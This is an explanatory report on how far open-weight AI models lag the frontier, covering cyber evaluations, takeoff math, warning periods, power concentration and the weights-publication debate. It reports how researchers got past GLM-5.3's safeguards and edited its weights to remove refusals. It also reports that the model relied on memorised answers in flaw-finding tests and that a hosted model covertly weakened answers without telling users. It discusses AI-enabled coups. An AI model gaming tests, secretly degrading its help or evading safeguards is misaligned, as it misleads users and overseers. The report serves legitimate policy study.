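The lag is the time between the dates when a frontier model and an open-weight model first reached the same capability score. In data that Epoch AI published in May 2026, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index when it came out on 20 April. The first closed model to score at least that high was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind.

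The capability gap compares scores on the same day. On 20 April, GPT-5.4 Pro, the best closed model in the data, was 6.1 points ahead of Kimi K2.6. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro and the gap grew to 7.8 points, but the time Kimi K2.6 had taken to match Gemini 3 Pro was still five months.

If the frontier speeds up, the gap can keep growing while the lag stays the same. In this invented example, the open-weight model is always exactly six months behind:

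| Month | Frontier score | Open-weight score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 105 | 100 | 5 |
| 12 | 115 | 105 | 10 |
| 18 | 135 | 115 | 20 |

These figures support both the claim that open-weight models are keeping pace and the claim that the gap has quadrupled in a year. Real data can also be reported either way. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on another index, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older. The best closed model by then scored 60.

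The score gap that corresponds to a one-month lag also varies between tests. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best scores on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, with open-weight models about seven months behind. If scores rose steadily, that lag corresponded to a gap of about 36 percentage points.

### From a year to three months, then four

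In 2024, Epoch put the lag at about a year. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* similarly reports that Meta's open-weight Llama 3 405B took more than a year to match GPT-4. Later, DeepSeek-R1 came only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, but did not fully catch up.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated a much shorter average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. That period includes much of the time in which the older method had found a lag of about a year, so the new figure does not show that open-weight models had suddenly narrowed the gap. The older estimate compared models on individual benchmarks, while the later one used Epoch's combined index, on which small differences between models often fall within the margin of error.

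Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 depends heavily on how it treats that margin. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model so far and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations.

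This gave an average lag of four months. When Epoch instead required its best estimate of the open-weight model's score to exceed the frontier model's, the lag rose to six months. An open-weight model might therefore plausibly have caught up after four months, but six months is the better estimate of when it probably had. The average gap in scores was 8 points, roughly the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

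### Tests by the British and American institutes

Government testers run the models themselves instead of collecting published scores. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first comparison of open and closed models' hacking skills. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a web application. Of these tasks, 18 are suitable for someone with no security background and 8 for experts with over ten years' experience.

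GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models of February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older.

AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older that was not at the frontier even when released. AISI's headline range of four to seven months therefore describes the best open-weight model, and others trail by more. The range for models released from January to September 2025 was six to ten months.

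AISI warned readers not to draw conclusions about other capabilities from its hacking results, and American evaluations have found longer lags when they cover more than hacking. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 to be four months behind in hacking but six months behind overall. In May, it had put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind across several fields, according to Signal and Syntax, compared with the five months AISI measured on narrow hacking tasks.

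AISI also said its result could not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump in hacking skill that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. At first they did not. When UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3 in July, it reached step 17 of the network attack on average, up from step 11 for GLM-5.2 but well short of step 28.5 for the leading American models. In a separate test with 41 flaws in Chrome's code, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading American models did so with about half of the flaws.

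Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came much closer. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, compared it with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and was calling for regulation at the time, so it had reasons to stress the threat. But Epoch's index of hacking skill, published on 16 October, showed a similar gap, with GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier.

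| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, average since 2023 | 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, several fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, all fields | 6 months |
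| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Given the differences in method, the later figures are not clearly larger or smaller than the earlier ones. A model that is months behind can still do damage. In another Epoch test, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

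### What the estimates leave out

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Frontier companies often have better ones in-house, such as the unreleased models METR saw at Anthropic. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, a public lag of four months means open-weight models are seven months behind what the company's own researchers have. The longer lag is more relevant to self-improvement, because companies use their internal models to help build the next ones. Open-weight developers also hold models back, but the known delays are short. Z.ai withheld GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety tests, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

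Public benchmarks probably understate how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. Epoch notes that these models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Private tests may overstate the gap, however, because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, some of which run them badly.

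Memorised answers are a related problem. When the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on finding software flaws, code memorised from training helped in about 80% of the model's successful runs (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). A model that recognises a known flaw may do much worse on new software.

Differences in harnesses also make the models harder to compare. In a test by the software company Graphistry, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 security tasks, while Claude Opus solved 35 in a harness Graphistry had built for such work, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. The harness may explain part of that lead. AISI did not tune its set-up for each open-weight model and thinks it slightly underestimated what they can do.

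The lag also depends on the user's computing power. A workable copy of GLM-5.3 needs far more hardware than most people own. Epoch estimated in 2025 that models small enough for a good home graphics card match the frontier within a year, so a hobbyist may be up to twice as far behind as a company that rents a rack of chips.

Someone with enough chips can close some of the gap by running more attempts. A long attempt at the network attack cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. If its true success rate was 10%, ten independent attempts would give it a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9^10). The simulated network had no defenders, but those at a real company might notice the failed attempts.

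Finally, two equally capable models may differ greatly in what they will help a user do. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques that failed against Claude. After they edited its weights to remove the refusals, it refused only 6% of harmful requests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* covers tests of GLM-5.2 by the non-profit SaferAI. The title overstates the model's capability, since CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker at hacking than the best American models. CAISI's tests do support the title's claim about safety. GLM-5.2 helped with exploits and blocked fewer sensitive questions about biology than American models did.

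For criminal use, the relevant models are those that comply with harmful requests. If the safeguards on hosted models work, the most capable of these may already be an open-weight model, in which case open-weight models do not lag for this use.

### What shortens the lag

Followers learn a lot from a leader's success, even when the method is secret. OpenAI did not publish how it trained o1-preview, but other companies could see from the model that long reasoning worked. DeepSeek found a way to do it within four months and published its method with its model, so later followers could use that method instead of finding their own.

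Developers can also use distillation, in which they send a stronger model many questions and train their own model to imitate the answers. This is cheaper than discovering good answers by trial and error. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at Graphistry suggested Z.ai had made GLM-5.2 this way from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers did not prove it, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios. GPT-5.5 came out less than eight weeks before GLM-5.2, so it could have influenced only the last stages of training.

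Distillation, which trains a "student" model on another model's outputs, could help explain uneven results. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises this possibility for Kimi K3. The student learns best what its developer thought to ask the other model about. It also cannot learn from a model that only the leading company can use, so distillation does little to narrow the gap with internal models.

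A leak can remove the lag for a particular model. In March 2023, somebody posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model online about a week after Meta had begun sharing them with approved researchers. That model was well behind the frontier, but someone who stole a frontier company's weights would have a frontier model immediately.

Followers also benefit when it takes less computation to reach a given level of capability. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about an eleventh of its figure for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only 1.8 points lower. Epoch calls the GPT-5 figure speculative, and part of the difference may come from distillation. Followers may not need a new pretraining run. Z.ai, for example, produced GLM-5.3 entirely by training GLM-5.2 further.

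### What lengthens it

Secrecy slows followers most when an advance depends on many small details that they cannot guess from the finished product. Anthropic gave this as a reason for redacting METR's study. If AI systems find more of these details inside a few companies, less of the knowledge will reach outsiders through papers or staff who change jobs.

The United States also restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, where most of the leading open-weight developers are based. Epoch's compute estimates are consistent with a chip shortage among these developers. From December 2024 to January 2026, the main Chinese open-weight models in its data each took between 3 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, with little growth over the period, while several American models took at least five times as much. DeepSeek V4-Pro reached 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP in April 2026. But some developers may have chosen smaller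 models because they are cheaper to run, so the figures do not show how much of the lag comes from the chip restrictions.

A company can also lengthen the lag by no longer publishing its weights. Meta published the weights of its Llama models but not those of Muse Spark, which it released in April 2026. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch's index, a level closed models had first reached two months earlier. The best open-weight model at the time scored 149.9, which put it eight months behind. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights, the lag that day would have been two months instead of eight, with the same technology.

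Alibaba decides case by case whether to publish a model's weights. Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through a hosted service. Alibaba published the weights for the original Qwen3.8-Max, but not for the September version when that version was released.

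## What is a lag worth under slow and fast takeoff?

An open-weight model four months behind the frontier may be nearly as capable as the best hosted model or far weaker, depending on how fast the frontier moves. A simple calculation illustrates the size of the effect, though it is not a forecast. If capability is a single number that doubles every *D* months, and the open-weight model stays exactly four months behind, at the short end of most estimates from 2026, then the best hosted model is 2^(4/*D*) times as capable.

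| Capability doubles every | Leader's capability, relative to the follower's |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.5 times |
| 4 months | 2 times |
| 2 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 16 times |

One way to measure a lag is to compare the length of the tasks that the leader and the follower can complete. According to *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, an Economist article republished by Hindustan Times, METR found that Anthropic's models could complete tasks that took a human engineer a little under an hour in early 2025, and more than a working day by June 2026. That is at least three doublings in about 16 months, or roughly one every five months. At that pace, when the leader can do an eight-hour task, a follower four months behind can do one of nearly five hours. If capability doubled every two months, the follower could do only a two-hour task.

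Self-improvement could also make each doubling shorter than the last. If the growth rate rises in proportion to capability (λ − β = 1 in the growth equation for algorithmic efficiency), capability follows a hyperbola:

*C* = 1 / (*k*(*T* − *t*))

Here *t* is the time in months, *k* is a constant, and *T* is the date at which the formula gives infinite capability, so it can describe only the months before *T*. A follower four months behind has the capability that the leader had at *t* − 4, which makes the leader's advantage

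(*T* − *t* + 4) / (*T* − *t*).

A year before *T*, the leader is 1.3 times as capable as the follower. Four months before *T* it is twice as capable, and one month before *T* it is five times as capable. The follower is four months behind throughout, so an official who tracked only the time lag would not see the capability gap widen.

### How followers keep up

The time lag may not stay fixed, however. Suppose the follower always has half the leader's capability. If capability doubles every four months, the follower is four months behind. If both developers speed up and double their capability every two months, the follower is only two months behind. Whether a fixed lag or a fixed capability gap is closer to the truth depends on where the follower gets its improvements.

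Many followers copy methods that a leader has published, or work them out from its products. Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* (2025) examined whether the leading country in AI could come to control more than 99% of world output. In the online discussion of the paper, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argued that copying would not keep pace. If AI sped up progress in one country 100-fold, engineers elsewhere would still need about as many months as before to take apart and understand a new product, so the time lag would stay the same while the capability gap became enormous.

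Davidson replied that copying should speed up as much as inventing does, since a copier can use AI too and starts with more clues. He and Kokotajlo partly agreed once they noticed that Kokotajlo was picturing a follower with only human engineers, while Davidson was picturing one with AI about as good as the leader's.

Open-weight developers would probably fall between these cases, because they would use their own, weaker models to help them copy the leader. Suppose that the leader's research becomes ten times as fast and the follower's copying only five times as fast. A lag of four months then shrinks to 24 days. But in those 24 days the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in eight months, so the follower is further behind in capability even though the lag is shorter.

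A follower that knows every method may still have fewer chips than the leader. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects of better algorithms and cheaper hardware. The "access effect" lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The "performance effect" raises what each developer can achieve with a given budget, so the biggest spenders usually stay ahead while others catch up to the leaders' earlier results.

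Suppose a follower has a third of the leader's compute but learns every new method immediately. It can match the leader's present model once algorithms are three times as efficient. This takes a year if efficiency triples annually, and six months if the pace doubles. In this case, faster progress shortens the lag even though the compute gap stays the same.

Followers that train on a leader's outputs depend on which models the leader sells. *Parker Whitfill's Quick takes* points out that self-improvement may not protect a lead. If OpenAI used GPT-6 to train GPT-7, and GPT-7 to train GPT-8, a rival could use GPT-8 to train its own GPT-9 without paying for the earlier steps. The gap between the rival's model and the best model on sale would then stay small at any takeoff speed.

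People who replied to Whitfill noted that a leader could keep its best models to itself or limit how much outsiders use them, though someone might steal the weights. If a leader held each model back for three months while capability doubled every month, its internal model would be eight times as capable as the one its rivals could learn from. Faster progress makes the gap depend more on the leader's decisions about access.

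A follower that gets no help from the leader and runs its own self-improvement loop may fall further behind in both time and capability. The next table uses the hyperbolic formula. The leader starts at a capability of 1, twelve months before its *T*, and the follower reaches that level four months later. With equal compute, the follower would repeat the leader's progress four months late, but in this example a shortage of compute halves the follower's *k*.

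| Capability | Leader reaches it in month | Follower reaches it in month | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 months |
| 2 | 6 | 16 | 10 months |
| 4 | 9 | 22 | 13 months |
| 8 | 10.5 | 25 | 14.5 months |

Most open-weight developers combine copying, distillation and their own research. If frontier progress speeds up and leaders keep selling their best models, the time lag will probably shorten while the capability gap grows. If leaders stop selling them, both the lag and the gap could grow.

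### The lag as a warning period

In a slow takeoff, governments can see from hosted frontier models what people will soon be able to do with open-weight ones. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between when experts can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and when it is widely available. Society can use this time to prepare defences.

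Four months is enough for some preparations but not for others. METR took about seven weeks to review Anthropic's evidence on automated research, and a review of that length would leave about ten weeks to act on the result. New York's RAISE Act takes effect about nine months after the governor signed the amended version, and EU countries had about two years to put the new Product Liability Directive into national law. Changing a whole society's habits can take even longer. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) note in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that governments took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood.

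A legislature that waits for a dangerous capability to appear at the frontier will therefore usually finish too late, even in a slow takeoff. It can avoid this by passing a general law in advance that lets an agency order tests, warn the operators of hospitals and power grids, and pay for defences. The agency could then act during each four-month warning.

Software makers can often write a fix quickly, but users take longer to install it. Suppose that a frontier model finds a flaw, the software maker publishes a fix the same day, and half of the remaining vulnerable computers install it each month. If open-weight models can exploit the flaw four months later, 62,500 of a million computers are still vulnerable. If the lag were two months, 250,000 would be, four times as many.

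The warning is useful only once somebody outside the company receives it. Dean Ball expects the automation of AI research to happen almost entirely out of public view (*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Foundation for American Innovation, 2026). Months of internal use add to the warning only if the company finds the dangerous capability in that time and tells the authorities. Developers do not always find such capabilities before release. If testers first notice a dangerous capability two months after release, only two months of a four-month lag are left.

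When progress is accelerating, a measured lag can also overstate how much warning governments will get. The lag is the time since the leader had the follower's present capability, but governments need to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present capability. In the hyperbolic model, a follower that always has half the leader's capability is 12 months behind when *T* is a year away, but it will match the leader's present model in six months.

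Toner suggests two ways to lengthen a buffer. Developers can delay the wide release of a new capability, as frontier companies already do by keeping their weights private. Researchers can also learn to predict dangerous capabilities earlier, for example through trials that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons. She supports both, but does not think governments could indefinitely keep a capability from spreading.

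Her reason is that a given level of capability becomes cheaper to reach every year. If reaching it costs $100 million at first and the cost falls by two-thirds each year, it costs about $1.2 million after four years. Bernardi and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3, which had been exceptional four years earlier. Publishing weights speeds this up, because people who download a model do not have to pay for its training.

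Toner compares a long-term ban on such a capability to controlling nuclear weapons if they needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants at first, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Rules for frontier models avoid this problem because those models still need huge data centres. But these rules alone cannot prevent an attack that uses last year's capabilities.

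For those capabilities, Bernardi and colleagues recommend adaptation, which they define as reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread. They divide the measures into avoidance, defence and remedy. To protect a hospital from AI-assisted hackers, a government could make attacks harder to carry out or easier to punish (avoidance). The hospital could install software fixes promptly and limit who can reach sensitive systems (defence). It could also have backup power and rehearse restoring its records (remedy). These measures work against an attacker with any model, including one nobody has identified.

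### When warnings overlap

Faster progress makes this approach harder because the warning periods overlap. Suppose every doubling of capability brings one new danger and the lag is always four months. If capability doubles every seven months, a government has at most one new danger to prepare for at a time. If capability doubles every month, it has four at once. If the lag shrinks along with the doubling time, fewer warnings overlap, but each gives less time to prepare. Toner accepts that her strategy could fail in such a world, especially if governments also had to handle economic disruption and a possible loss of control over AI.

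Legislation would fall further behind than testing. During the nine months between signature and effect in New York, capability would multiply by 2.4 if it doubled every seven months, and by about 23 if it doubled every two months. Lawmakers could take emergency measures sooner, but they would have to decide on them knowing much less about the models.

A large gap means that new dangers appear first in closed models. In 2024 Elizabeth Seger of Demos, a British think tank, told TIME that if the gap kept widening, regulators would not have to worry so much about open models, both for this reason and because closed models are easier to regulate. But an open-weight model far behind the leader can still be dangerous in absolute terms.

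Suppose that a model can design an effective biological weapon once its capability is eight times today's frontier level. If capability doubles every two months, the leader reaches that level in six months, and a follower four months behind reaches it in ten. By then the leader is four times as capable as the follower, but the weapon the follower can design is no less deadly. If capability doubled every seven months instead, the follower would need 25 months. The faster takeoff therefore makes the follower weaker relative to the leader, but it also makes the follower dangerous 15 months earlier.

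The leader's stronger models could help defend against the follower's weaker ones. Pilz and colleagues expect this to work best in fields such as computer security, where a better model may find and fix flaws before a weaker one can exploit them. In biology, even a much better model may not find a cure for a poison that a weaker model has designed, because designing a poison may be much easier than curing it.

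Defences also have to reach the people who need them. A security model may need access to private networks and permission to act without waiting for a person, which many network owners will be reluctant to give. Pilz and colleagues think governments may have to pay for such defences, since companies may not develop them unprompted. In the software example, a leader that finds ten times as many flaws does not make computers safer until their owners install the fixes. If installation stays as slow as it is now, a faster takeoff will mostly help attackers.

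### Could a short lead be decisive?

A few months' lead has rarely settled a contest between countries, but it could be worth far more in a fast takeoff. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years. If that took four years, a four-month lead would be worth about eight years of ordinary progress. At 100 times the ordinary rate, which Kokotajlo considers possible, a six-month lead would be worth 50 years. A model six months behind, whether open-weight or closed, could do little to restrain the leader.

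Such a lead would be decisive only if the leader could use it to do something that others could not undo. Davidson accepted that six months could be a huge advantage while software was improving explosively, perhaps like having 1,000 times as many researchers who each thought four times as fast. But once software progress slowed, followers would end up with AI about as good as the leader's. Pilz and colleagues similarly find that followers catch up when leaders approach a ceiling on useful performance. If the leader still needed many years to build factories, mines and power plants, its rivals could use the same technology before it had finished.

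Kokotajlo expects industrial growth to start before the software explosion ends. He thinks the leader could own more than half of the world's useful physical capital by the time others have comparable AI. Davidson agreed that a country could outgrow the rest of the world if it managed this within six months, but was unsure whether physical capital could double in under three months so soon. He also thought existing companies would have bargaining power. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips, could refuse the leader's terms and wait six months to deal with a rival. Kokotajlo replied that a superintelligent AI could steal ASML's data or hire away its suppliers.

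The dispute is mostly about how fast machines and factories can multiply, and there is even less evidence about that than about software. Davidson's caution seems more reasonable, because construction and mining involve delays that better designs can shorten but not remove. Scarce computing capacity also limits software progress. Toner told The Economist that AI companies must divide it between paying customers, training and research. A leading company could give more of it to research by turning customers away, but would lose the income that pays for new data centres.

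*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, models this question for two competing economies. The leader has an advantage in technology, AI use and hardware for 3 to 24 months, and the simulation follows both economies for 20 years. Sytsma ran thousands of simulations because nobody knows the correct values for most of the inputs. Imitation and other forces eroded the lead in some simulations, while in others the lead compounded until the follower could no longer recover.

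One input is the yearly rate at which a technology gap grows or shrinks without other influences, which Sytsma varies from −0.3 to 0.5. Taken alone, the lowest value would reduce a 20% lead to about 4% in five years, while the highest would make the leader about nine times as advanced as the follower. The highest value is based partly on Eth and Davidson's estimates for automated AI research and partly on Sytsma's assumption that the leader keeps a quarter of its extra speed after others imitate it. Leaders would keep less if they published their weights and methods.

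In the simulations, a lead could also become permanent without self-improvement, if widespread use of AI produced better AI and enough income to buy more hardware. A follower could delay or prevent this kind of dominance, but could do little about an intelligence explosion once it was under way. Early action generally worked much better than late action, and Sytsma warns that the time to act may be shorter than a normal policy cycle. The model assumes that AI can replace all human labour and works reliably, so it does not show how likely these outcomes are. But it gives governments a reason to watch whether leads are growing, instead of waiting for one to become obvious.

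### Concentrated power and hurried development

A large lead is also a danger inside the leading country. Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?* summarises research by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how a small group could use AI to seize power. Today a coup needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, but a leader who could replace them with obedient AI systems would not need it. A few people with exclusive access to superhuman hacking, persuasion and planning could also increase their power gradually until they could take over.

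A follower's model gives others some protection. A parliament or court whose AI is nearly as good as the government's can use it to check the government's claims and find weaknesses in its systems. These checks are much weaker if the government's AI is five times as capable. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies share frontier systems with several parties and that governments buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier. Both measures can use hosted models, but the hosting company can withdraw them.

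A small lead carries its own risk, because developers may hurry. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay in former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, argues that every month of lead matters for safety, and that rivals in a close race would abandon caution. A company four months ahead can use two months for extra tests and remain two months ahead. If capability doubles every seven months, this reduces its advantage from 1.5 times to 1.2 times. If capability doubles every two months, the advantage falls from 4 times to 2 times.

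A lead therefore lets a company be careful but doesn't motivate it to be. In *AI 2027*, which imagines a fast takeoff, the leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals but still races to keep its lead. A lead over open-weight models also gives a company little time for caution if another frontier company is only weeks behind. Agreements between the leading companies would create more time for testing than a longer open-weight lag would.

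Experts disagree about whether faster development would make conflict between countries more likely. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage argues that the race already leads developers to cut corners and could end in accidents, misuse or war. Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger comes from the long period before artificial general intelligence, when governments are unsure how far their rivals have progressed and may miscalculate. By her reasoning, faster progress could make relations between states more stable. But it would also give testers less time to examine new models and hospitals less time to install fixes.

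## Should the weights of models that can do AI research be published?

A leading AI developer's advantage depends partly on what it lets others do with its best model. In June 2026 Anthropic began selling access to Claude Fable 5 but withheld much of the model's help with developing frontier AI. The resulting dispute is a useful test of the arguments about publishing weights, because the model can do some AI research and Anthropic did not want others to use it for that.

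### Anthropic's limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners may use, but has extra safeguards. Willison (2026) quotes the original system card, a 319-page document about the model's abilities and safety, which describes limits on help with AI development. Fable 5 still answered requests such as building a pretraining pipeline, spreading a training run over many computers or designing AI chips, but Anthropic deliberately weakened the answers, for example by changing the user's prompt or steering the model's internal activity. The card disclosed this policy, but Anthropic did not tell users when it affected them.

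Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent 0.1% of all requests, Anthropic would weaken up to 30% of the answers they receive. They probably send more than 0.1%, which would lower that percentage.

Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) explains that the company worried about speeding up other developers whose systems pose similar risks but who may lack comparable safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, so the limits also served its commercial interests.

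Anthropic apologised within two days. In a statement quoted in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), the company said it had hidden the limits because users can probe a visible safeguard, which therefore takes longer to make robust. Anthropic kept the limits but now tells users of its apps when it passes a flagged request to a weaker model, initially Claude Opus 4.8. Customers who connect their own software get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September successor, mentions blocked tasks in biology and cybersecurity but not in AI development. That omission does not establish that Anthropic dropped the limits.

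### Howard's objection

Jeremy Howard, who heads the non-profit research group Fast AI, argued that if a company with the best model is worried about self-improvement, it should agree not to use that model for frontier research and should give everyone else access to it. He claimed that the frontier would then stop advancing and no dangerous imbalance of power would develop. Anthropic was instead using its best model for its own research while limiting how others could use it. Howard himself wants to open self-improvement up to as many people as possible rather than slow it down.

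His claim about the frontier is only partly right. Suppose company A has a model that scores 100 and stops using it for research. Company B, whose best model scores 95, uses A's model to build one that scores 105. The frontier has advanced, and B must now stop using its new model for research, while A can use it to overtake B. The rule would not stop progress, though it might slow it, since companies would gain less from taking the lead.

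His claim about power is stronger. If AI made the leader's research 1.7 times as fast, as METR's figures suggest for Anthropic, and a follower had no AI help, the leader would pull ahead by more than eight months of ordinary progress every year. But followers still have weaker Claude models and other companies' products, so the limits deprive them only of the difference between those and Fable 5.

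Other critics objected to the loss of access and to the secrecy. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, warned that medical researchers would lose help with the AI part of their work. Dean Ball said the policy strengthened the argument that companies exaggerate AI's dangers to justify monopolies. Anthropic says the limits should not affect the vast majority of AI research. But it admits that it chose broad coverage over precision to launch sooner, so the limits have probably blocked some harmless work.

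Howard's argument supports equal access more directly than it supports publication. Anthropic could remove the imbalance by giving everyone the same hosted model its own researchers use. People who also want the weights have a further reason, because a company can withdraw hosted access or quietly make it worse.

### The arguments for publication

The best-known argument for publication is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that 235 companies had signed it by 2 August. The signatories came to include Nvidia, Amazon, Meta, Google and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. Many have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open-weight models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out such chips. Google and OpenAI signed while keeping the weights of their own best models private.

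One argument in the letter is that open weights make customers independent of a few suppliers. In June, for example, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* explains that the controls amounted to a ban on both models because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality. The government mostly lifted them on 30 June, after Anthropic had improved its safeguards. A company running its own copy of an open-weight model would not have suddenly lost access to it.

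Customers who use open-weight models still depend on developers to publish the next one. Meta stopped publishing the weights of its best models, and Alibaba decides case by case. Customers can keep an old copy, but it falls further behind each month, and in a fast takeoff it might soon be of little use for research.

The letter also argues that outsiders cannot detect some failures of closed models. The Fable 5 case supports this, since the public learned about the hidden weakening of the hosted version only because Anthropic disclosed it. Researchers with the weights could have found it by running the model themselves and comparing its answers with those of the hosted version.

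But weights do not reveal how a company uses its models internally or how much of its research the models lead. To learn that, an authority needs records and embedded evaluators, neither of which requires publishing the weights. The letter's comparison with open-source software is also weaker than it looks. When someone finds a flaw in open-source software, its maintainers can publish a fix, and users want to install it. But if researchers find that an open-weight model can help build a weapon, anyone who wants that help will keep the old version.

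Published weights help safety research because they let researchers outside the big companies study a model's internal workings, train it in different ways and repeat each other's experiments. An older or smaller model is good enough for much of this work. The newest model matters most to researchers who study behaviour that appears only in highly capable models, and a developer could let them work on the weights inside its own data centre. But the developer would then choose its own critics, unless an independent body decided who got access.

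Finally, the letter argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Hosted models can meet some of this need. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos to selected defenders of important software before wider release. A small hospital or a foreign company may not be among those selected, and an open-weight model may be the best available to them, although publishing the weights gives attackers the same model on the same day.

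### The arguments against publication

The main argument against publishing the weights is that a developer cannot undo it. Anthropic changed Fable 5's limits within days, and the government suspended the model and later allowed it again. Nobody could have done this if the weights had been published. The open letter concedes that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

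Supporters of publication reply that an irreversible decision is harmful only if it adds a serious danger. This argument is good when similar models are already public, but weaker for a model with new research abilities, because testers may discover what it can do only after release. Withheld weights can still be published later, so if the danger turns out to be real, waiting a few months does much less harm than a mistaken release.

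People can also remove the safeguards from published weights, as Fasano and colleagues did with GLM-5.3. The usual reply is that hosted models are not safe either, because users find ways around their safeguards and thieves may steal the weights. Anthropic thinks a highly capable state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards. But theft by one state is much less dangerous than a download open to everyone, including people who could never carry out such a theft.

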